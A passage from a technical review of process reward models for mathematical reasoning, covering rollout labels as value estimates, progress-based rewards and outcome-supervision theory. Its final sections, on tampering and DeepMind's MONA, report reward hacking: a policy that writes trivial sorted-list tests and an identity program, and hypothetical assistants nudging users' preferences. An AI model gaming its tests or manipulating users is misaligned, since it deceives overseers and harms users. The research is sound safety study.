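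In practice, the methods differ in the number and placement of the outcomes they use. Long prefixes rarely recur, so an ORM normally has one outcome per prefix and must estimate the average outcome from similar prefixes. For a ten-step solution, it gets a single outcome copied to all ten steps, whereas eight rollouts per step supply 80 outcomes. The Math-Shepherd PRM may have beaten its ORM because it trained on more outcomes, without its labels measuring anything new. MiPS tried giving the ORM extra solutions, which adds outcomes but does not necessarily concentrate them around the mistakes.

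After the last step there is nothing left to sample, so the rollout label there simply is the outcome label.

### What a hard label measures

Hard labels look more like verdicts on a step. But *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes the hard label as the maximum over the rollouts' results, which is 0 with probability (1 − *V*)<sup>N</sup> when the rollouts are independent. The expected hard label is therefore

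$$\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{hard}} \mid h] = 1 - (1 - V)^N$$

The expected hard label is also a value, namely the chance of success for a completer that gets N tries from the prefix and has a perfect answer checker to pick out a correct one. The table gives this value for different numbers of rollouts.

| Completer's value *V* | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
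| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A step that leaves the completer a 5% chance of reaching the correct answer usually gets a bad label with eight rollouts and nearly always gets a good one with 64. The choice of computing budget therefore affects which steps count as good, whereas a human's judgment of a step doesn't depend on the number of rollouts.

The expected hard label rises whenever *V* rises. A PRM that fitted hard labels perfectly would therefore rank prefixes in the same order as one that fitted soft labels perfectly, and its scores could be converted back to *V*. With N = 8, for example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a value of 0.25. Hard labels compress the differences among promising prefixes and stretch those among poor ones, but a PRM trained on them still learns a function of the completer's success rate.

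### The answer key as the only outside standard

A related argument is that the labelling program checks continuations only against the reference answer. For a fixed completer, the label depends on the prefix, the completer's random choices, and that answer. Mistakes in the prefix tend to lower the label because the completer has some mathematical skill.

If two steps leave the completer equally likely to finish correctly, their labels follow the same distribution, however different the steps are. The nonsensical line in the masks solution would therefore get about the same label as a sensible line that also arrived at 12. To tell the two lines apart, a reader has to use a standard for judging steps, which an answer key does not contain.

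Some researchers see the reliance on the answer key as a strength. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* that, in this setting, only the binary outcome reward is accurate and free of built-in assumptions. They therefore chose the value of each prefix as their training signal.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, classify Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as outcome-supervised PRMs because each step's score reflects how later rollouts turn out, not whether the step itself is right. They consider this reliance on outcomes a weakness and add that it makes the actual error hard to locate.

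### Correct steps with low value, wrong steps with high value

The distinction would matter little if correct steps always had high value and wrong steps always had low value. The counting example in the previous section had exceptions of both kinds: a valid method that the completer could not carry out, and a wrong figure that it sometimes corrected. How often such cases arise depends on the task.

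Yu and colleagues labelled steps from GSM8K and Game of 24 in two ways, first for correctness alone and then for being both correct and helpful in reaching the answer. The two sets of labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K and 56.9% of the time on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6, for example, the step "4 + 6 = 10" is correct arithmetic, but 1, 1 and 10 cannot make 24, so the step's value is zero for any policy that does not backtrack.

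They then used trained models to guide a search. The policy proposed several next steps, and the search continued only from the highest-scoring ones. In Game of 24, a model trained on correctness alone failed to guide the search to correct answers. An outcome-trained value model raised the share of sampled solutions that were correct from about 10% to about 80%. On GSM8K, with 20 samples, the two models scored nearly the same, at 65.9% and 65.8%.

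Value can therefore be much more useful than correctness for steering a search. The GSM8K result also shows that accuracy on easy mathematics is weak evidence of which one a model has learned. The 98.6% agreement figure leaves out steps that are wrong but still lead to the right answer, like the one about the masks, because both sets of labels required a step to be correct.

Human labels also complicate the Qwen team's distinction, because DeepMind's judges had to look ahead too. Under their instructions, "4 + 6 = 10" would have counted as a major mistake even though the arithmetic is correct, because the solver would have to undo it.

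### Whose value function?

The equivalence between the two kinds of label also requires the same model to write the solutions and complete them. Math-Shepherd did not meet this condition. LLemma-7B completed solutions that other models had written, and the PRM then scored solutions from policies with up to 70 billion parameters. The PRM's labels estimated LLemma's chances of reaching the correct answer, whereas the ORM's labels reflected the chances of the models that wrote the solutions. The two reward models therefore predicted different things, and neither predicted the larger policies' success. Snell and colleagues came closer to meeting the condition by having PaLM 2 complete its own solutions.

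This kind of mismatch makes the PRM a value function for the wrong policy, but its labels still estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, not whether a step is correct. A stronger completer raises the labels of hard but sound steps, but it also raises the labels of wrong steps because it recovers from more of them.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes the same point about reward models in general, including those trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Nikulkov argues that the score partway through a reply should equal the expected final score, given the text so far. This expectation depends on the policy that writes the rest, so it shifts when reinforcement learning changes the policy. Nikulkov adds that the partial score captures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality".

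### What a network learns from outcome labels

The derivation applies to a model that fits its labels perfectly. A real network is trained on limited data and may reduce its loss in some other way, so the source of a label does not determine what the network learns from it.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of an outcome reward model (ORM) trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising correct steps was easier for the network than working out the answer internally. They also warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, undesirable behaviour may help produce a highly rated outcome. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

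The loss function matters too. Jia and colleagues took the Math-Shepherd solutions, discarded the rollout labels, and kept only whether each final answer was right. Their model outputs a probability $p_t$ that the prefix up to step *t* contains an error. It combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares only that prediction with the outcome:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t} w_t\, p_t \qquad\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

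The formula gives more weight to prefixes that look faulty. If two prefixes have an error probability of 0.1 and two have 0.9, a plain average is 0.5, but with α = 1 this formula gives 0.65. This softens the rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. When Jia and colleagues applied the rule strictly, using only the highest error probability, the model soon became an ORM that gave meaningful scores only at the last step.

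ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 after training with the softened rule, which uses less labelling information, and 27.8 after training on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

This gain did not come from outcome labels alone, because the weakest-link rule adds the assumption that a final answer is correct if and only if every step is. The masks solution violates this assumption, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make their labels noisy. They also chose α using the human-marked MATH portion of ProcessBench, so the method relied on a little human judgement. Still, their result shows that outcome labels can train a model that is closer to a judge of steps than one trained on rollout labels.

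Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results with a model that reasons in writing about a solution, labels every step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only when that final prediction is right. After training on 3,200 labelled solutions, one 4-billion-parameter model improved its F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, although no reward depended on its step labels.

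Their explanation is that careful checking of the steps makes the final prediction more accurate, so training reinforces the checking. They state the conditions as a lower bound on *I*, the information that the written reasoning *Z* carries about the true step labels *Y*. Here *D* is the true outcome, *R* is the model's internal representation before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ is its error rate in predicting outcomes:

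$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

*H* measures uncertainty, and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The first term is large when the model cannot guess the outcome without reasoning. The second is small when its final predictions are accurate, and the third is small when knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is correct. If all three conditions hold, the reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct.

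The effect was weaker under less favorable conditions. On tasks for AI agents, where a failure may come from an action the agent never took, the gains in locating the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes on mathematics problems, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for spotting failed solutions. Prior ability also mattered, since the models could already find many errors before training. When one of them had to give labels without writing any reasoning, its F1 rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could reason first.

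These results count against a general rule that outcome labels produce value functions, but they are weaker evidence about rollout labels. In both experiments the training signal applied to the solution as a whole, so the network could assess the steps internally in whatever way helped. Rollout labels give each step its own numerical target. A network that scored the nonsensical masks line as wrong would incur a higher loss there, because the line's label is close to 1. Training on rollouts therefore pushes a network towards predicting value in the cases where value and correctness differ.

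### Scoring a whole solution

The right way to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are.

Value estimates are successive forecasts of a single event. Multiplying Monday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's forecasts of rain on Saturday does not give the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose a value model scores two solutions to the same problem:

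| | Scores after each step | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Solution B | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The model gives solution B a much higher chance of being right, but the product is higher for A because A has fewer steps. The minimum is the same for both because it reflects only how difficult the problem looked at the start.

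The last score avoids these problems because a good forecast already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for PRMs trained on rollouts, and found in best-of-N tests that it usually worked better with these models than the product or the minimum. They note that this departs from the original purpose of a PRM. A user who keeps only the last score uses the model as an ORM.

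Math-Shepherd's use of the minimum is easier to defend for hard labels. Labels that were perfect in OmegaPRM's sense would form a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, so the product, the minimum and the last label would all be equal. The three rules give different results once the scores are graded or noisy.

### How far the field has accepted the description

Several research groups now describe their models as value functions from the start. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines a step's score as a Q-value, which in reinforcement learning is the expected result of taking a given action in a given situation. Adding a given step to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the Q-value of a step equals the value of the prefix that ends with it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* divides existing PRMs into step judges and Q-value-style models.

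In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) call the models trained by Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM "value-based process verifiers". They put models trained on the correctness of the current step, such as OpenAI's, in a separate class. The training target determines what counts as a label error. If a correct but difficult step has a true success rate of 0.1, a label near 0.1 is wrong as a judgement of correctness but accurate as an estimate of value. Sun, Li and colleagues therefore treat the soft label as unbiased, with its variance, *V*(1 − *V*)/N, as the only source of error.

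They reduce that variance without extra sampling. The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one step later, so rollouts from the next step also help estimate the value of the current one. In their simulation, combining the two made eight rollouts about as precise as ten. The combination improved best-of-32 selection on MATH500 by 2.2 points. More precise labels of this kind would still leave the difficult step at 0.1.

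Textbooks define reward models differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an ORM as predicting, at every token, whether the text will end with a correct answer. It describes a PRM as predicting whether each step is correct, but adds that developers can supervise a PRM with rollouts and outcome data. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often blurs the distinction between reward models and value models, and defines a reward model as one that assesses a step independently of the overall outcome.

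The method of Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, shows how small the gap between the two kinds of supervision can become. They first train a verifier on final answers, with the outcome copied to every step. Citing the proof from Yu and colleagues, they interpret its score $f_t$ after step *t* as the chance of a correct answer. They then measure the relative change from one step to the next:

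$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1} - f_t}{f_t}$$

If the score falls by half or more, they label the new step and everything after it incorrect. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 (a relative change of −0.63) counts as an error, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 does not. They then train a second verifier on these labels and call this process supervision. No person reads the steps and no completer samples from them, so the only outside information is the answers used to train the first verifier.

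The labels can still find some mistakes. In a test on calculations whose two sides did not match, Lu and colleagues reported that 85% of the steps flagged at this threshold were errors and that 90% of the errors were flagged. But mismatched calculations are among the easiest errors to recognise. Fan and colleagues retrained AutoPSV on 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions, and it reached an F1 of only 45.3 on ProcessBench. Their own method reached 77.7 from the same base model with 3,200.

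AutoPSV also differs from the other value-based methods in that it scores a step by how much the forecast changes rather than by how high it is. This separates a poor step in a promising solution from a good step in a failing one, even when both leave the same chance of success, because only the poor step lowers that chance.

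## The view that a step reward should measure progress towards the answer

Lu and colleagues used changes in a forecast to label steps. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step reward should measure this kind of change. They accept that a PRM trained on rollouts learns a value function and that the final answer is the standard of success. They object to how such PRMs were designed, because in reinforcement learning automatically labelled PRMs had beaten ORMs by only 1 to 2%, which they thought raised "serious doubts" about their usefulness.

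They also argue that a step reward should help the policy reach correct final answers rather than mainly measure mathematical correctness, because a language model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach those answers. For example, a failed first attempt can show which method to try next.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking steps in difficult, open-ended mathematics, draws the opposite conclusion from the same disappointing results. It attributes them to rewards that measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct "in any absolute sense". Rewarding progress would not answer this objection, because a progress reward also depends on where the step could lead.

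### Separating a step from its starting point

The argument for rewarding progress begins with beam search, which works like the search Yu and colleagues ran on Game of 24. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam, and drops the lower-scoring continuations in each round.

Setlur and colleagues give an example with two partial solutions in the beam and three possible next steps from each. Ranking by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20. This can happen if the first solution starts with a 0.60 chance of success and the second with 0.30. The bad step leaves the first at 0.55 and the good step raises the second only to 0.50, so the search abandons the second solution.

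Value gives a step credit for the promise of everything written before it. The advantage removes that credit by subtracting the value of the earlier prefix. With *h* for the prefix and *h* + *s* for the prefix extended by step *s*:

$$A^{\pi}(h, s) = V^{\pi}(h + s) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

In the invented counting problem from earlier, the completer succeeded in six of eight attempts from the problem statement alone, so every solution starts with an estimated success rate of 0.75.

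| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Human-judged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 333 multiples of 3" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Correct |
| "There are 201 multiples of 5" | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.375 | Incorrect |
| "Count the numbers divisible by neither…" | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | Correct |

The advantage reveals the wrong figure, which had received a good hard label, but it gives the valid, laborious method the worst score of the three. The nonsensical line in the masks solution would score about zero, because the chance of reaching 12 was already high before it. It would lose the credit it had under value but get no penalty.

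Setlur and colleagues do not discard value altogether, because a search also needs to know which prefixes are promising. They score each step with an "effective reward" that combines the two:

$$V^{\pi}(h + s) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(h, s)$$

The first term is the policy's chance of success after the step. The second, weighted by α, is the progress the step makes, measured with a model μ called the prover.

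### Why the prover should be a different model

The policy could serve as its own prover, but in reinforcement learning this would add nothing. Standard policy-gradient training raises the probability of a step according to how well solutions turn out after it. Subtracting *V*(*h*), which is the same for every step from *h*, does not change the expected update. The effective reward with μ = π is

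$$V^{\pi}(h+s) + \alpha A^{\pi}(h,s) = (1+\alpha)\,V^{\pi}(h+s) - \alpha V^{\pi}(h)$$

so it pushes the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward alone, with a step 1 + α times as large. Training on outcomes therefore already rewards progress as the policy itself would measure it, at least on average.

A very weak prover would not help either. It fails from nearly every prefix, so its success rate hardly changes from one step to the next. A very strong prover can solve the problem from the question alone, after a useless restatement of the question, and often after a mistake, so its advantages are also close to zero for good and bad steps alike.

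Setlur and colleagues look for provers between these extremes in a family called best-of-K. Such a prover gets K attempts from the policy and succeeds if any of them is correct, so its value is

$$V^{\mu}(h) = 1 - \big(1 - V^{\pi}(h)\big)^K$$

The expected hard label has the same formula, although a hard label does not measure progress. The table shows how far apart two possible next steps are under such a prover.

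| Policy's values after the two steps | Gap at K = 1 | Gap at K = 4 | Gap at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Extra attempts help to separate steps on hard problems up to a point, but on easy problems they hide the difference.

A theorem in the paper makes the requirements more precise. For a small update with learning rate γ, the policy's improvement is at least proportional to

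$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s \sim \pi}\big(A^{\mu}(h,s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big(A^{\mu}(h,s)\,A^{\pi}(h,s)\big)\Big]$$

The variance term is large when the prover gives clearly different scores to the steps that the policy might take. The second term is negative when the prover tends to give higher scores to steps that reduce the policy's own chances of success. Neither term includes the prover's overall strength, so a weaker model can help a stronger one if it distinguishes well between the stronger model's steps and its scores do not conflict too much with the stronger model's.

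The proof assumes exact values for every possible step. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that, under this assumption, it makes no difference whether the reward uses the prover's value or its advantage. The theorem therefore supports choosing the prover carefully, but only the beam-search argument and the experiments can support using advantage instead of value.

### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues call a model that predicts a prover's advantage a process advantage verifier (PAV). Its training data are still rollout labels. For each policy, they collected more than 300,000 prefixes, estimated each prefix's value from about 20 rollouts, and trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters to predict those values. To get the advantage under a best-of-K prover, they converted the predictions with the formula above and subtracted each prefix's result from that of the next.

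A PAV built this way uses no outside information that an ordinary rollout-trained PRM lacks. Any gain comes from using the same forecasts differently.

The policies were Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search with the effective reward and a best-of-4 prover was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM. The paper's abstract gives the saving in computation as 1.5 to 5 times, but in its results section PAVs matched the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy with a tenth of the computation for the two smaller policies and a fifth for the largest.

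These comparisons change the search method as well as the reward. Two other comparisons, both with the 9-billion-parameter policy, better isolate the effect of the reward. Beam search with the effective reward was eight times as efficient as beam search with value alone. When the PAV only ranked finished solutions, its gain over the ORM was about 4%.

The choice of prover affected the results as the theory predicts. With the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers at every beam size. The 27-billion-parameter policy gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size.

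Another result suggests a second reason for the gains. Partway through a solution, the effective reward predicted the final outcome better than the learned value did, especially in early steps. No score could predict the outcome better than an exact value, so some of the gains may come from the effective reward compensating for errors in the learned values.

Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller policies on either the effective reward or outcome rewards alone. With the PAV, accuracy was more than 7% higher, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies. The policies soon surpassed it during training, but the PAV built from it continued to help. Setlur and colleagues left open how to automatically choose a good prover for a policy that keeps changing.

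They also tried using the prover's value as the reward instead of its advantage. The policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, wrote the right formula and answered 104,005 (the correct answer is 12,650). A capable prover can solve a problem after a restatement, so the restatement has a high value every time, but its advantage is roughly zero. The policy kept this habit and did not learn to earn the larger rewards for correct answers.

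### When outcomes are enough to learn step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examined how much more data a learner needs when it sees only outcomes instead of step rewards. They assume that every step has a true reward. Process supervision reveals each reward, and outcome supervision reveals only their sum. The learner has a fixed collection of past attempts and a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It chooses the candidate whose summed step rewards best match the recorded totals.

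Their main theorem limits the error that results when the learner uses this reward function to evaluate a policy π. With high probability,

$$\big|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *J* is the policy's true average reward and *Ĵ* is the estimate. *H*, the horizon, is the number of steps in an attempt, *n* is the number of recorded attempts, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The coverage *C* is the largest ratio between how often π takes a given step in a given situation and how often the policy that produced the data took it.

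Doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. The number of attempts grows polynomially, as a fixed power of *H*, rather than exponentially. Guarantees for process supervision also depend on *C*, so Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from the polynomial factor.

The result is surprising because a learned reward could be too high at one step and too low at another and still give the right total. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If the errors before that point varied much between attempts, the errors after it could not cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong.

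This argument fits language models badly. The state from which a model writes its next step is normally the whole text so far, so solutions that begin differently never reach the same state. In their discussion of training on preferences, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that *C* then becomes essentially a ratio between the probabilities of complete texts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, that ratio is above one million. The same large *C* applies to process supervision, so the formal comparison still holds, but both guarantees may be of little practical use.

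The theorem is also limited to data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data as they train. They again found that outcomes are almost as good as step rewards if coverage is bounded. But they also compared the two in terms of *d*, the number of dimensions in the reward function, instead of coverage. For a class of two-step problems they constructed, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as *d*² with step rewards but exponentially in *d* with outcomes alone.

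### Advantages add up to the outcome

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the process reward. In a written solution with *T* steps, the advantages under a prover μ add up as follows, where *x* is the problem and $h_t$ is the prefix after step *t*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(h_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer correct}\} - V^{\mu}(x)$$

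The intermediate values cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remaining term, $V^{\mu}(x)$, is fixed before the policy writes anything. A policy that maximises its total progress therefore maximises its chance of a correct answer, whichever prover measures the progress.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove with a small example that values do not cancel in this way. The example is retold here as a choice between two methods. The solver picks method B or method C and then finishes carefully or carelessly. The prover would pick B, and it always finishes carelessly.

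| Choices | True reward | Sum of prover's values | Sum of prover's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained to maximise the sum of values would choose C, although B with a careful finish is better. The sum of advantages ranks all four correctly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie call the common practice of using a learned value function as the reward "theoretically incorrect". They object to adding up values during reinforcement learning, and this objection does not apply to selecting solutions by their last score.

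The guarantee for advantages also depends on adding them up. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, not with that of later steps. In the example, choosing C earns 1/2 immediately and choosing B earns nothing. For a policy that finishes carefully, the effective reward would favour C whenever α is above 2/3, and their reinforcement learning runs used values of 3 and 5. The second term of their theorem measures this kind of conflict between prover and policy. Their experiments suggest that it was not a serious problem on MATH, but no theorem rules it out for other provers and tasks.

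Both theorems assume that the recorded outcome is correct. If an answer checker accepts a wrong answer, the learner has to divide a mistaken reward among the steps, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. Two solutions with the same final answer also get the same total reward, even if a person could follow only one of them. The statistical result shows that outcomes can replace step rewards that add up to the outcome, but Ought, like Uesato and colleagues, wanted process supervision partly for properties that a final answer does not record.

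### Later tests and revisions

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a judge model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They objected that hard labels treat a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Their alternatives include labels based on the effective reward and labels based on the ratio of the success rate after the step to the rate before it. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

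They prompt the judge to reason about whether the step is correct, although the label comes from success rates. A judge that rightly accepted the laborious method in the counting problem would get no reward under the ratio rule, because the success rate fell to zero. The written reasoning may look like an assessment of correctness while training pushes the judge to base its verdict on progress.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* provides a more direct test of the labels. Its researchers labelled the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each set. Their own rollout-free method measures how much a step *s* raises the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer $a^*$, compared with *M* plausible wrong answers $\tilde{a}_m$:

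$$r = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid x, s)}{p(a^* \mid x)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{a}_m \mid x, s)}{p(\tilde{a}_m \mid x)}$$

A step scores log 2, about 0.69, if it doubles the probability of the correct answer and leaves the probabilities of the other answers unchanged, but it scores zero if it doubles all of them. The researchers also tested a merged version that gets some of its labels from rollouts. The table includes PRMBench, a benchmark that grades judgements of steps on nine qualities, such as consistency and redundancy.

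| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | Labelling time (rollout value = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout value | 27.7 | 38.8 | 1.00 |
| PAV effective reward | 36.6 | 49.6 | 1.17 |
| Contrastive | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.16 |
| Contrastive, merged with rollouts | 36.8 | 60.7 | 0.30 |

Adding progress to the labels made the model better at finding errors, even though the labels still came from final answers. In best-of-8 selection on MATH500, accuracy rose from 45.4% with rollout values to 47.2% with PAV labels. This supports the claim that earlier rollout-trained PRMs fell short partly because of their design. But the PAV labels also used a second model as prover, with four more rollouts per step, so measuring progress may not account for the whole gain.

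On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, the model trained on PAV labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on rollout values (43.8 against 38.8), but it was no better at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones, which weakens the result. It scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one 75.7% of the time, against 75.9% for the model trained on rollout values.

The same researchers tested their formula without the wrong answers, so that it rewarded only a rise in the probability of the correct one. The resulting model ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. They think an unsound step can make the right answer look more likely.

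Several recent methods reward related quantities. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each step by the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer. It treats the previous log-probability as fixed during training, so the policy cannot gain by lowering it. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. *IG-Search* (2026), which trains models to look up documents, has a safeguard closer to the contrastive one. It compares the model's confidence after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading uninformative ones, so a search earns a reward only if its results help.

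## The view that the source of the label decides whether supervision is process-based

Rewarding progress changes how developers use the final answer, but they still judge each step by it. Some AI safety researchers object to this. They hold that a reward is process-based only if it does not depend on what happened after the step, regardless of whether it arrives at every step or once at the end. By this standard, rollout labels are a form of outcome supervision, because they record what happened after the step in several rollouts.

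### The tampering argument

Uesato and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in discussing their 2022 experiments. They imagine an assistant that works with the same users repeatedly and is trained to maximise their total satisfaction. The assistant can earn more reward by serving the users better, but also by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Either behaviour raises reported satisfaction, so training reinforces it. Safety researchers call such nudging tampering, meaning that a system corrupts the feedback that trains it.

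Now suppose that users rate each action as it happens, and that training credits each action only with its own rating. The assistant may still do things that change what users want, but those changes affect only later ratings. The earlier action gets no credit for those ratings, so training does not reinforce the manipulation.

Developers could instead keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering, but Uesato and colleagues argue that this works only when someone can detect the tampering. A system's influence on people's preferences is hard to establish, and decisions that look harmless one at a time can add up to a large effect.

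The protection comes from separating an action's reward from its consequences, which frequent ratings alone do not do. If users waited a month and then rated each action by how satisfied they had become, every action would have its own rating, but the incentive to shape their preferences would return. For the same reason, it matters whether a person who scores steps is deferring to the steps' results. Uesato and colleagues add that the distinction depends on the whole procedure that produces the data, which the code often does not fully describe. For example, a developer can run the same PRM training code on human-judged labels and on rollout labels.

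### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this argument into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps to earn the reward, none of which is enough alone. Such hacks are hard to catch because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

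Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$\text{ordinary:}\;\; \max_{s_t}\; r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\;\; \max_{s_t}\; r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for step *t*. The approval $r^A_t$ is an estimate of how much the step will help later. It comes from an overseer, who can be a person or a trusted model and who doesn't check what the step leads to. A long plan earns reward only if the overseer can see why each of its steps is useful.

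In one experiment, the policy, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, did short programming tasks in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. The policy then wrote a program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed.

After about 500 training steps, the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The policy trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA policy earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

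Both policies received the same rewards at the same steps. Their training differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the earlier step of writing tests. Rewarding every step therefore did not prevent the hack. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that process supervision under ordinary reinforcement learning encourages a process that looks good and achieves a high final reward, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

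In 2022, Uesato and colleagues tried a method close to MONA that treated each step as a separate episode. The policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, a PRM trained on human-judged labels picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate the chosen steps. Their outcome-based version picked the best of 96 complete solutions instead.

### Which step rewards MONA excludes

Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on directly observing a step's consequences. They write that this rules out several automatic ways of producing step-level feedback, citing three papers as examples, including *Math-Shepherd*. In a post about the work, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that approval must not include "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes", a description that fits rollout labels.

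The paper treats dependence on outcomes as a matter of degree and lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Limits the policy to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the policy continues | Gives no credit for a good step whose use the overseer cannot see |
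| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and not point it out |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The policy may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | With an accurate simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
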